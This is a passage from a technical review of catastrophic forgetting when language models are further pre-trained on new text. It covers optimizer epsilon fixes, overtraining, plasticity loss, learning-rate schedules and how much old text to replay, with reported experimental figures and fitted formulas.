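The order of the corpora by forgetting is better supported than the sizes of the differences. The Korean runs used a higher learning rate than the others, because the researchers chose the rate at which each model learned the new text best. The 410-million-weight model forgot about eight times as much after Korean as after code, but when it trained on code at the Korean rate, its forgetting rose to 0.325 nats and the gap shrank to about twofold. With only three corpora, a random ranking would also be right one time in six for any one model. The measure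 did worse across different models, where its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance as a pass.

The threshold of a thousand occurrences also needs care with larger updates. In an update of 40 million tokens, it equals 25 occurrences per million, but in an update of 6 billion tokens, a word could meet it while being 150 times rarer. Keeping the rate fixed seems more sensible than keeping the count fixed, but that is a guess.

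#### Raising epsilon

The remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer only. In the example above, the weight with a constant gradient of $10^{-7}$ then moves by 0.1 percent of the learning rate instead of 91 percent, while a weight with a constant gradient of $10^{-3}$ still moves by 91 percent. This adds no computation and requires no list of missing tokens. Han's group tried it on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, again with 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven of them it removed between 39.4 and 67.9 percent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as before. One of the seven, the 410-million-weight model, learned about 7 percent worse when they averaged six seeds instead of three, but this is within its unusually large variation.

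Two other methods worked about as well: freezing the embeddings of tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences, and updating an embedding only when its token appears in the current batch. Since all three methods stop the same drift differently, the benefit probably comes from stopping the drift rather than from a side effect of $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ also helped preserve task performance. After an update on mathematics with a little replay, Pythia-6.9B lost an average of 3.2 points across five standard tests at the default setting, but only 0.5 points with $\epsilon$ raised to $10^{-5}$.

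Repairing the embeddings after training does not work. The embeddings of tokens absent from the new text drift mostly along one common direction, but subtracting that direction from the finished model recovered less than 5 percent of the forgetting. Removing the rest of the embeddings' change made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Apparently, training also adjusts the embeddings in ways that compensate for the drift.

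The method has mostly been tested on short runs of 40 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the smallest web update that Öncel's group tried. The longest replay-free run, 400 million tokens of code on the 410-million-weight Pythia, caused 1.27 nats of forgetting, and the method removed 56 percent of it. That result is encouraging, but 400 million tokens is still far below a production budget.

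The eighth model, with 160 million weights, collapsed at the learning rate where it learned most. It forgot 3.1 nats, and raising $\epsilon$ increased the forgetting by 22 percent. At a tenth of that learning rate, raising $\epsilon$ reduced forgetting by 73 percent. Raising $\epsilon$ cannot fix a run whose learning rate is too high, and it applies only to algorithms that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam but not the newer Muon.

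The output-layer change also does less when the new text uses familiar words. Han and colleagues trained three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, and the change removed only 6 to 15 percent of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, the parts of the body that process each position separately, removed 28 to 45 percent but reduced learning by up to 15 percent. Raising $\epsilon$ in the whole body removed about a third of the forgetting in both models where they tried it. It did not reduce learning in one model, but reduced it by 6.7 percent in the other. A newer English crawl resembles Alpaca because it contains nearly all the ordinary English vocabulary, so the output-layer change should help much less there than it does with Korean.

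### When a small model runs out of room

The causes above would exist even in a model with unlimited storage, but real models can store only so much. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter (weight), so a model with 6 million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information. The number of training tokens per parameter helps indicate how full the model might be. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 120 million tokens for this model. Developers often train small models on far more, because a small model takes little computing to run even after long training.

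To show the limit, the researchers pre-trained 6-million-parameter models on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. More Spanish in the mixture lowered the Spanish loss but raised the English loss, and no mixture achieved a low loss on both. They then continued training two models on Spanish, one that had seen 20 tokens per parameter and one that had seen 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. A penalty kept each model's predictions on text it had generated close to its original predictions. The model that had seen fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and adjusting the penalty changed only how much worse.

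The model with 20 tokens per parameter forgot little partly because it had learned less English in the first place, so the comparison does not mean that developers should stop pre-training early. A better test compared models of different sizes trained to the same pre-training loss. The larger ones forgot less, presumably because the same knowledge took up a smaller part of their capacity. Under a strong penalty against forgetting, the small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target Spanish loss even after 100 passes through the data.

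Nearly all of these models had fewer than 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred how full the models were from their size and training length without measuring it. Adding replay reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did, so a model with spare capacity still needs old text in its training data.

Larger models seem to forget less when trained on the same amount of new text. In the Korean experiments, forgetting fell from 0.66 nats at 410 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the larger model had also received only 0.003 new tokens per parameter, compared with 0.1 for the smaller one. When Han's team continued training the 12-billion-parameter model at a low learning rate, forgetting rose from 0.044 nats at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million. Larger models therefore forget less partly because they have seen fewer new tokens per parameter, and these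 runs cannot separate that effect from the effect of spare capacity.

Limited capacity is more likely to be a problem for small released models than for the largest ones. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, while Kimi K2 trained on about 15 per parameter.

### Overtrained or just fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in a model of practical size in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They applied the same kind of instruction tuning to saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pre-training went on, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3 percent lower on instruction following and 2 percent lower on a science test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.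 They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

This fits the capacity account, but another of their experiments suggests that longer training also makes a model's weights more fragile. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models that had trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and the noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Random noise brings no new information that could compete for storage, so the greater damage shows that the weights themselves had become more fragile. In the curvature formula from the previous section, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, the movement $\Delta$ stays the same and the curvature $H$ has grown. The weights could be more fragile because the model is full, since every weight in a full model matters, but the experiment does not prove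 this.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue instead that the low learning rate at the end of pre-training lets the weights settle where the loss is sharp, meaning it rises steeply on all sides. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and then dropped. Sharpness and the forgetting caused by later fine-tuning both stayed flat during the constant phase and surged when the rate dropped. If token count alone were responsible, both should have risen throughout.

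Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every one of their small runs, long or short, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Neither account explains all the evidence, so both processes may contribute. Rofin's group blames the falling learning rate "rather than token budget alone", but acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. The cause matters in practice because a developer who suspects sharpness can start an update from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, whereas a model that has run out of capacity needs more parameters.

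### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a model slower to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting but can make it worse, because a model that learns less from each token needs more tokens or larger steps to adapt.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 rounds. After each round they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. At first, practice on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Later the trend reversed in every model. The reversal came after the first round in the two smallest and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters.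 They fitted the point of reversal with

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion parameters this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion. These figures are in line with the OLMo results, but they extrapolate far beyond the largest model tested. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the reversal by a factor of only about 1.8.

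The effect was small. The largest model's learning curve improved by a little over 1.5 percent before the decline began. Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also eventually declined, so switching languages was not the only cause. The team looked for a cause in growing weights, inactive units and attention that had become too narrow or too diffuse, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

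*FIRE* (2026) describes a continual pre-training experiment in which models with longer first phases reached a worse loss in the second. Resetting all the weights before the second phase gave a worse result than continuing, because the reset also discarded everything useful the model had learned.

### Where in the network forgetting happens

Earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether forgetting occurs in the early attention layers, the lower layers or the feed-forward layers. Han and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to researchers inferring the location from how far the weights moved, which does not show that the movement caused the forgetting. But experiments that intervene on the weights have also produced conflicting results.

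When Kaplan's group trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94 percent of the new facts and its accuracy on old ones fell to 78 percent, the same as with full training. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, kept accuracy on old facts at 93 percent, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones. In that experiment, both learning and forgetting came mainly from changes to the feed-forward weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* instead found the shared shift mostly in the attention weights that write content into the network. The Transformer it measured had no feed-forward layers where the shift could have appeared, though the same collapse and recovery also occurred in a version that had them.

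The kind of new text probably explains part of the disagreement. New facts in a familiar language mainly change how the model associates names with answers, which happens in the model's body. In Korean text, most English words never appear as the correct next word, so the output embeddings drift as well. The training algorithm also matters. The simplified memory used plain gradient descent, and the output weights of the old answers hardly changed because their gradients were so small. Adam enlarges these small steps, so the same weights can change more.

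Removing the strongest direction of change from the finished model restored most old facts in OLMo 2 1B, but a similar edit to the output embeddings after Korean training recovered almost nothing. This difference remains unexplained. The OLMo edit covered every layer except the embeddings, and the new training text was a set of short documents about people or products, so the network may have had less time to adapt to the shift.

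## The learning rate and its schedule

The learning rate affects every cause of forgetting described so far, because it sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers who resume training have to choose a peak rate and a schedule, which is how the rate rises and falls during the run. Researchers have reported good results with peaks from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. This range is tenfold largely because they tested very different kinds of update.

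### Warm-up and cosine decay

A typical pre-training run raises the rate in a straight line during a short warm-up and then lowers it along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{T_w} & t \le T_w\\[8pt] \eta_{\min} + \dfrac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right) & t > T_w\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the rate at step $t$, $T_w$ is the warm-up length and $T$ is the total run length. The warm-up usually takes 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the steps, and the final rate is commonly a tenth of the peak. With a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a final rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, the rate is about $2.3\times10^{-4}$ a third of the way through the run and about $1\times10^{-4}$ at two-thirds.

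The warm-up prevents unstable steps at the start. The decay matters because the program computes each gradient from a small sample of the text, so its direction is partly noise. While the steps are large, this noise keeps the weights moving around, and the loss stays above the lowest value the weights could reach. As the steps shrink, the weights settle and the loss drops.

The last checkpoint of a run therefore predicts text best, and it is normally the one developers release. But it is awkward to resume training from, because the model learns little from each new token at the final learning rate, and raising the rate moves the weights away from where they had settled. The formula also doesn't define a rate for further training, since it ends at step $T$, which the developer had to fix before the run began.

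### Re-warming a finished model

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of raising the learning rate again, which they call re-warming. They first trained models with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English data set from 2020, while lowering the rate from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. They then trained the models on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Two schedules held the rate constant, at $3\times10^{-5}$ or $3\times10^{-4}$. Three others re-warmed it to $1.5\times10^{-4}$, $3\times10^{-4}$ or $6\times10^{-4}$ and then lowered it to a tenth of that peak. None of these runs used replay.

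The models forgot least on both data sets at the low constant rate, $3\times10^{-5}$, but they learned German worst at that rate. They learned the new text clearly better with all three schedules that rose and fell than with either constant rate. With a higher peak they learned more and forgot more, although the differences were small across a fourfold range of peaks. The constant rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ was a poor choice. On SlimPajama the model learned even less with it than at $3\times10^{-5}$, presumably because the rate never fell and the weights never settled.

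With a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 nats after training on SlimPajama and to 3.56 after training on German. The German update thus quadrupled the model's perplexity on the Pile. Yet both models predicted the new text better than the retraining baseline did, with a loss of 2.50 compared with 2.53 on SlimPajama and 1.11 compared with 1.25 on German. Re-warming solves slow learning but not forgetting, so Ibrahim's group combined it with replay.

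Setting the new warm-up to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of the steps led to similar losses after 50 billion tokens. Skipping it caused a brief spike in loss at the start, partly because the researchers had reset Adam's running averages. Outside teams rarely have access to these averages.

Re-warming itself causes some of the rise in loss on the old text. When the researchers re-warmed a model to $3\times10^{-4}$ and gave it more of the Pile, its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 nats, compared with 0.35 when the new text was SlimPajama. With a peak of $6\times10^{-4}$, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45. They concluded that models recover slowly from re-warming even on familiar text. But their curves cover only the first 100 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token schedule. The learning rate was still above three-quarters of its peak, and most of the decay, which normally lowers the loss, had yet to happen.

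### Why later studies chose lower rates

Li and colleagues updated a 3-billion-weight model 113 times, once for each new monthly crawl. The first training run, on 110 billion tokens, had a peak rate of $3\times10^{-3}$. In the runs they used for tuning, each update had about 1 billion tokens and its own small cosine schedule, and every update rose to the same peak. These are the average regrets over all the months:

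| Peak rate of each update | Backward score (earlier months) | In-distribution score (current month) |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-3}$ | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.060 | 0.042 |

The model learned the current month best at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$, one-thirtieth of the peak rate in its first training. Higher rates made both scores worse. Lower rates reduced forgetting a little, but the model learned each new month less well.

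Li's group tuned on ten months of data, where peak learning rates of $1\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$ gave the same backward score, 0.002. The two rates gave different scores only in the full run, so a short pilot can miss the harm a higher rate does after many updates.

Öncel and colleagues found that a still lower rate worked best for recalling dated facts. They updated Gemma-3-1B, an open model from Google, at nine peak rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ and tested it on questions drawn from dated news stories. Scores peaked near $3\times10^{-5}$ and fell sharply at higher rates. Too high a rate hurt scores more on questions about events before the model's knowledge cutoff. Average accuracy on general benchmarks stayed flat at the lower rates and was still rising at $3\times10^{-4}$, where recall of the dated facts was already much worse.

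They describe the two best rates as about ten times apart. Benchmark accuracy was still rising at the highest rate they tried, so the sweep did not find the best rate for accuracy, and the gap could be larger. They acknowledge that the sweep covered only one model, but in less detailed sweeps on other models, the shares of answers gained and lost both rose with the rate. At high rates, losses nearly equaled gains in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and exceeded them in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Gains exceeded losses by the most at rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$.

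The three groups were solving different problems:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Öncel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | Newer English collection, or German | The next month's English crawl | English web pages from after the cutoff |
| New tokens per update | 200 to 300 billion | About 1 billion when tuning | 6 or 40 billion |
| Updates in a row | 1 | 113 | 1 |
| Main measure | Held-out loss | Held-out loss by month | Questions about dated facts |
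| Peak rates that worked | 1.5 to $6\times10^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{-4}$ | About $3\times10^{-5}$ for facts |

Li's group suspects that it needed a lower rate than Ibrahim's group did because of the size and number of its updates. A SlimPajama run had about 132,000 steps to benefit from a high rate and then settle, while a monthly update had about 1,900. Any damage from re-warming could also recur 113 times.

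The size of the distribution shift probably matters too. An English model has a lot to learn from 200 billion tokens of German, so the benefit of a high learning rate outweighs the harm. It has much less to learn from one more month of the same crawl, and in the test on the Pile, re-warming the learning rate did harm even when the text wasn't new.

The same model can have two best learning rates, depending on what is measured. Öncel and colleagues suggest that recalling a specific fact depends on precise associations in the weights, which large steps disturb, while general skills are spread more widely and survive. A developer who tunes the rate on benchmark averages could therefore damage the time-specific knowledge that the update was meant to improve.

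Comparing rates with the peak of the original run also exaggerates the disagreement. Li's original peak was ten times Ibrahim's, but both runs ended at $3\times10^{-5}$. Li's best peak was about 3 times that final rate, and Ibrahim's re-warmed peaks were 5, 10 and 20 times it. This comparison is still rough, since a safe rate also depends on the model's design and the amount of text in each step.

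### Schedules with no fixed end

If a developer knows that more updates will follow, it makes sense to avoid lowering the learning rate at the end of each one and raising it again for the next. Ibrahim's group proposed an infinite schedule, in which the rate warms up once, falls to a moderate constant and stays there for as long as new text arrives. To release a model, the developer copies it and quickly lowers the rate to its minimum while training the copy. The next update resumes from the checkpoint saved before this final decrease. Training the copy takes extra computation, because its final steps do not carry over to the main model.

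In a test on three successive portions of SlimPajama, 100 billion tokens each, the infinite schedules and a repeated cosine gave similar losses. The main advantage of the infinite schedules was that the developer could stop training at any time. But the portions were random samples of the same data set, so the test involved no distribution shift.

In *Beyond Cosine Decay*, Singh, Janson and colleagues (2025) compared the repeated cosine and infinite schedules on data that changed during training. They trained a 570-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, program code and German, in that order. The repeated cosine rose to $3\times10^{-4}$ each time, while the infinite schedule held the rate at $1\times10^{-4}$ or $2\times10^{-4}$ after its first decline. During training on code, every version of the infinite schedule gave a lower loss on the English text than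 the cosine. Compared with the cosine, the model learned code slightly less well at $1\times10^{-4}$ and about equally well at $2\times10^{-4}$, where it still forgot less.

Part of the benefit at $1\times10^{-4}$ could come from smaller steps, because the cosine averages about $1.65\times10^{-4}$ over a run. Smaller steps can't explain the benefit at $2\times10^{-4}$ unless the final decline was long, so avoiding the re-warming probably helped. The effect on benchmarks was modest. After the update on code, average English accuracy was 38.6 percent with the cosine, 39.3 with a constant $2\times10^{-4}$ and 40.1 with a constant $1\times10^{-4}$. Replay made far more difference, raising all three above 46. After German, the schedules differed by less than 0.05 points on German tests, too little to support the paper's conclusion that the infinite schedule adapts better.

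Li's group tried three other ways to avoid repeating the same high peak:

- The reciprocal square root schedule lowers the rate in proportion to roughly one over the square root of the number of steps, so it never reaches an end. A short cooldown after each month produces a usable model. To keep the number of steps equal, their version continued from the cooled model and warmed it up again, which gives up some of the original idea.
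- The autoregressive schedule keeps a cosine for each month but takes the month's peak from one long cosine that covers all the rounds so far. The peak falls roughly as one over the number of months, so after a few dozen updates it is close to the minimum.
- The schedule-free method changes the training algorithm to average the weights over many steps, which does much of the work of a falling rate. Its best rate was also $1\times10^{-4}$.

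With 440 billion tokens in total, the backward scores were 0.082 for the ordinary repeated cosine, 0.067 for the reciprocal square root, 0.063 for schedule-free and 0.058 for autoregressive. The in-distribution scores, in the same order, were −0.011, −0.007, −0.004 and −0.002. Each schedule that forgot less also learned the current month less well, so the choice of schedule mostly trades one against the other. None came close to the backward score of 0.007 that the repeated cosine reached when old months made up half of each update.

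Whether less forgetting is useful depends on the subject. The autoregressive schedule cut the backward score on mathematics questions from 0.048 to 0.023 and also improved results on current ones, because old web pages remain good sources for mathematics. It made both scores worse on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, because most of what the model had kept from earlier years dated from before the library existed.

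### A formula for the loss curve

A developer could try to predict an update's results instead of running a sweep each time. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula for the loss at every step of an update. They trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on FineWeb and then on Knowledge-Pile, a collection of specialist text. For comparison, they trained other models on only one of the two data sets. The updated model's loss started on the FineWeb-only model's curve and moved towards the Knowledge-Pile-only model's curve.

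With a constant learning rate, the gap between the updated model and the FineWeb model after $t$ steps followed

$$\Delta L(t) = B\left(1-(Et+1)^{-\beta}\right)$$

where $B$ is the gap's eventual size, and $E$ and $\beta$ determine how fast it opens. For the old text $B$ is positive, which is forgetting, and for the new text it is negative. If $\beta = 0.5$, the gap reaches half its eventual size when $Et = 3$ and three-quarters when $Et = 15$. Most of the damage comes early, and five times as many steps add only another quarter.

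When the rate changes during the run, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much training has taken place. Wang's group therefore replaced $t$ with $S_1$, the sum of the learning rates of all the steps, and added the effect of the schedule itself:

$$L = L_0 + A\left(S_1^{\text{old}}+S_1^{\text{new}}\right)^{-\alpha} - C_1 S_2^{\text{old}} - C_2 S_2^{\text{new}} + B\left(1-\left(1+E\,S_1^{\text{new}}\right)^{-\beta}\right)$$

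The labels "old" and "new" refer to the original run and the update, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to measured losses. The quantity $S_2$ measures how far the rate has fallen:

$$S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{i}\left(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k\right)\lambda^{\,i-k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.999$$

Lowering the rate increases $S_2$ and raising it decreases $S_2$, with the effect building up over the next few thousand steps to 1,000 times the size of the change. Re-warming from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ therefore lowers $S_2$ by 0.27, which raises the loss, and lowering the rate again restores $S_2$. This matches the rise in loss that Ibrahim's group saw on the Pile, and it suggests that much of that rise would have reversed later in the schedule.

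The formula predicts that a model learns new text better if it has not fully settled by the end of its original training run. Wang's group measures this with the loss potential, which is the run's final learning rate divided by its peak. In their experiments, models with a higher loss potential reached a lower loss on the new text, whether or not the researchers re-warmed the learning rate. They recommend that developers also release a checkpoint from before the decay. DeepSeek had started its 6-trillion-token programming update from such a checkpoint. Outside teams usually don't have one, and it isn't always the best choice, because the best loss potential falls as the developer gives more weight to the old text. The best peak rate also falls.

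The formula also indicates whether the loss on old text will ever recover without replay. This depends on the loss that a model trained only on the new text would eventually reach on the old text. If the starting model's loss is already below that level, it will not recover however long the update runs. If it is above, the loss rises at first, then falls and may eventually drop below where it started. Ibrahim's results illustrate the first case. A model trained only on SlimPajama had a loss of 2.51 on the Pile, compared with 2.17 for the starting model. The update raised the loss to 2.44, which is 79 percent of the way to 2.51. For German, the corresponding level was 3.97, and the update went 77 percent of the way. These figures are approximate because the models trained only on the new text had seen fewer tokens in total.

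If a developer gives the old text enough weight, the formula predicts that the weighted loss from the first section stays above its starting value however long the run is, so the best decision is not to update. The formula can also help predict the loss on text that belongs to neither data set, because the loss on several other collections was close to a fixed mixture of the losses on the old and new text.

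Wang's group fitted the formula to runs with some schedules and accurately predicted others. It also worked for Llama-3.2-1B when a public web collection was substituted for the model's closed original corpus. But the formula is an empirical fit, and two of its features may not hold for larger or heavily trained models. The gap term was the same wherever in pre-training the update began, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that overtrained models forget more. The gap term also did not change with model size. Consistent with this, Ibrahim's 10-billion-weight model forgot only slightly less than the small one after SlimPajama (0.23 nats compared with 0.27), but the Korean experiments showed a much larger difference between sizes.

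### What a low rate costs

In most of these studies every run had the same number of tokens, so a low rate meant less learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* instead continued every run until it reached the same loss on the new text. Its models, which had 6 million weights, trained on English until their loss reached 3.2 nats, then on Spanish until their loss on Spanish was also 3.2 nats. Lower rates in the Spanish phase caused less forgetting, but the models needed more steps.

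Once the rate was low enough, the number of steps grew in exact proportion as the rate fell:

$$\eta \times \text{steps} \approx \text{constant}$$

When the learning rate is very small, training follows nearly the same path through the space of possible weights whatever the exact rate, so halving the rate only halves the speed. An update that needs 10 billion tokens at $2\times10^{-5}$ would need about 20 billion at $1\times10^{-5}$ and would cause about the same forgetting. This agrees with the formula from Wang's group, where the gap depends on the sum of the rates.

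A developer can use the relationship to find the lowest useful learning rate by comparing two short pilot runs, one at half the rate of the other. If the run at the lower rate needs twice as many steps to reach the same loss, the rate is already in this range, and lowering it further would waste computation. If it needs noticeably fewer than twice as many, a lower rate may still reduce forgetting. Nobody has checked where this range begins for models of practical size.

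The same experiments also varied the learning rate used for the initial English training. Models trained on English at a higher rate forgot less when they learned Spanish, even though all the models had the same English loss before the Spanish training began. This fits the evidence that a low rate at the end of pre-training leaves the weights in a sharper part of the loss landscape, where further training does more damage. A team that starts from someone else's checkpoint can't change how it was trained, but it can change the mix of text in the update. With replay, which mixes some of the old text into the new, the small models could train on Spanish at a high rate and finish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes.

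## How much old text to replay

Mixing old text into an update usually cuts forgetting sharply, but in a run of fixed length, each replayed token takes the place of a new one. The best share of old text depends mainly on how much new text the developer has and how much it differs from the old.

### What a point of replay costs

Ibrahim and colleagues compare replay shares at equal compute, meaning every run trains on the same total number of tokens. With a budget of 100 billion tokens and a 5 percent replay share, 5 billion tokens are old and 95 billion are new. Each additional percentage point of replay replaces another billion new tokens with old ones.

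A developer who wants to train on all 100 billion new tokens has to lengthen the run instead. At a replay share $r$ the total becomes $100/(1-r)$ billion tokens, which is 105 billion at 5 percent, 133 billion at 25 percent and 200 billion at 50 percent. Each additional percentage point of replay adds more tokens than the one before. Going from 5 to 6 percent adds 1.1 billion, and going from 50 to 51 percent adds 4.1 billion.

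### The English and German experiments

Ibrahim's group tested several shares on its 405-million-weight Pile models, re-warming the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$ each time. These are the results of the German update, which had about 200 billion tokens in total:

| Replay share | German tokens (billions) | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 198 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
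| 5% | 190 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 180 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 150 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining baseline | 200 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Increasing replay from zero to 1 percent removed just over half of the forgetting and raised the German loss by 0.01 nats. Increasing it from 25 to 50 percent left 50 billion fewer tokens for German, lowered the Pile loss by only 0.09 nats and raised the German loss by 0.06.

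The best row depends on $\lambda$, the weight the developer gives to the old loss. If both losses matter equally, 50 percent replay gives the lowest average, although 25 percent is close behind. If German matters three times as much as the old text, 25 percent is best. If it matters nine times as much, 5 and 10 percent are practically tied for best. No replay is best only if German matters roughly 100 times as much. These calculations treat a nat of German like a nat of English, which is only approximate because the tokeniser was built on the Pile and probably cuts German into smaller pieces.

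The newer English collection, SlimPajama, needed much less replay. With 5 percent, the Pile loss was 2.23 instead of 2.44, and the loss on SlimPajama rose from 2.50 to 2.51. Ibrahim's group therefore chose 5 percent for the English update and 25 percent for the German one, since higher shares hardly improved the average and used up new text. They then compared these models with models retrained on everything:

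| Update | Old loss, continued / retrained | New loss, continued / retrained | English benchmark average, continued / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, 405 million weights, 5% replay | 2.23 / 2.17 | 2.51 / 2.53 | 35.14 / 34.30 |
| German, 405 million weights, 25% replay | 2.33 / 2.26 | 1.16 / 1.25 | 32.48 / 32.43 |
| SlimPajama, 10 billion weights, 5% replay | 1.79 / 1.72 | 2.00 / 2.02 | 47.68 / 48.00 |

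The continued models matched the retrained ones only on average. In all three cases they were worse on the old text, by 0.06 or 0.07 nats, and better on the new text. Neither German model kept the original Pile model's English score of 33.95, so matching the retrained model did not mean keeping the old abilities.

The benchmark average for the 10-billion-weight models also hides one large gap on MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge test, where the continued model scored 28.79 and the retrained one 37.78. Replay did not cause the gap, since the model continued without it scored 29.94. Ibrahim's group suspects that the models had too little training data, but the continued and retrained models had each processed about 600 billion tokens. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the retrained model may have been the only one to learn the test's format. With one run per condition, the results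 cannot settle this.

### Predicting the mixture from small runs

A sweep like this is too expensive for a large model, so two groups fitted formulas that predict the losses for mixtures nobody has tried. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, started from the Chinchilla formula for training from scratch, in which loss falls as the model and the data grow, and added the mixture:

$$L(N,D,q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,q^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(q+\delta)^{\gamma}}$$

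Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens in the update, and $q$ is the share of those tokens that come from the kind of text whose loss is being predicted, which is replayed text for the old loss and new text for the new loss. The other nine letters are constants, fitted separately for the two losses. The last term is a penalty for scarcity of that text, and it grows quickly as $q$ approaches zero.

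To fit the constants, Que's group continued pre-training Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters on six fields, including code, law and chemistry. They used nine mixtures of old and new text, from all old to all new, and up to 26 billion tokens. On average, the formula accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in the old loss and 98.0 percent of the variation in the new loss.

They then used the formula to choose a mixture for training a model with 1.8 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, mostly chemistry. The model's loss on general text started at 2.8602 and could rise by at most 3 percent. The formula recommended 92.4 percent chemistry and 7.6 percent replay. It predicted losses of 2.9458 on general text and 1.7284 on chemistry, and the actual losses were 2.9445 and 1.7291. The predictions were very accurate, but the limit is looser than it sounds, because a 3 percent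 rise in this loss is about 0.085 nats, which raises perplexity by about 9 percent.

The formula requires a set of small training runs for every new field. Another version avoids most of this training by adding a term for how learnable the field is, estimated from the model's initial loss on it and how fast that loss falls at the start. This version takes about 1 percent of the usual training compute for a new field, but it accounted for only 86 percent of the variation in the new loss on fields left out of the fit.

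#### The critical mixture ratio

*CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets stricter conditions. The loss on general text must end no more than 0.05 nats above its starting value and must have practically stopped rising before the run ends. The critical mixture ratio is the largest share of new text that meets both conditions.

They trained four models, with 460 million to 3.1 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They continued each on 20 billion tokens of financial and general text in several mixtures, at a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. For each mixture they fitted the change in the two losses after $T$ tokens:

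$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} = a_1T^{p_1}+b_1, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{old}} = a_2T^{p_2}+a_3T^{p_3}+b_2$$

The old loss needs two power terms because it first rises and then falls. The turning point $T_0$ is the token count at which

$$a_1p_1T_0^{\,p_1-1}+\mu\left(a_2p_2T_0^{\,p_2-1}+a_3p_3T_0^{\,p_3-1}\right)=0$$

where $\mu$ is the weight on the old loss. They set it between 100 and 7,000, so $T_0$ falls almost exactly at the peak of the old loss. If $T_0$ comes before the end of the budget and the final loss is within the limit, the mixture is acceptable. The critical ratio then follows a third fitted curve, $R^{*} = a_4T^{p_4}+b_3$.

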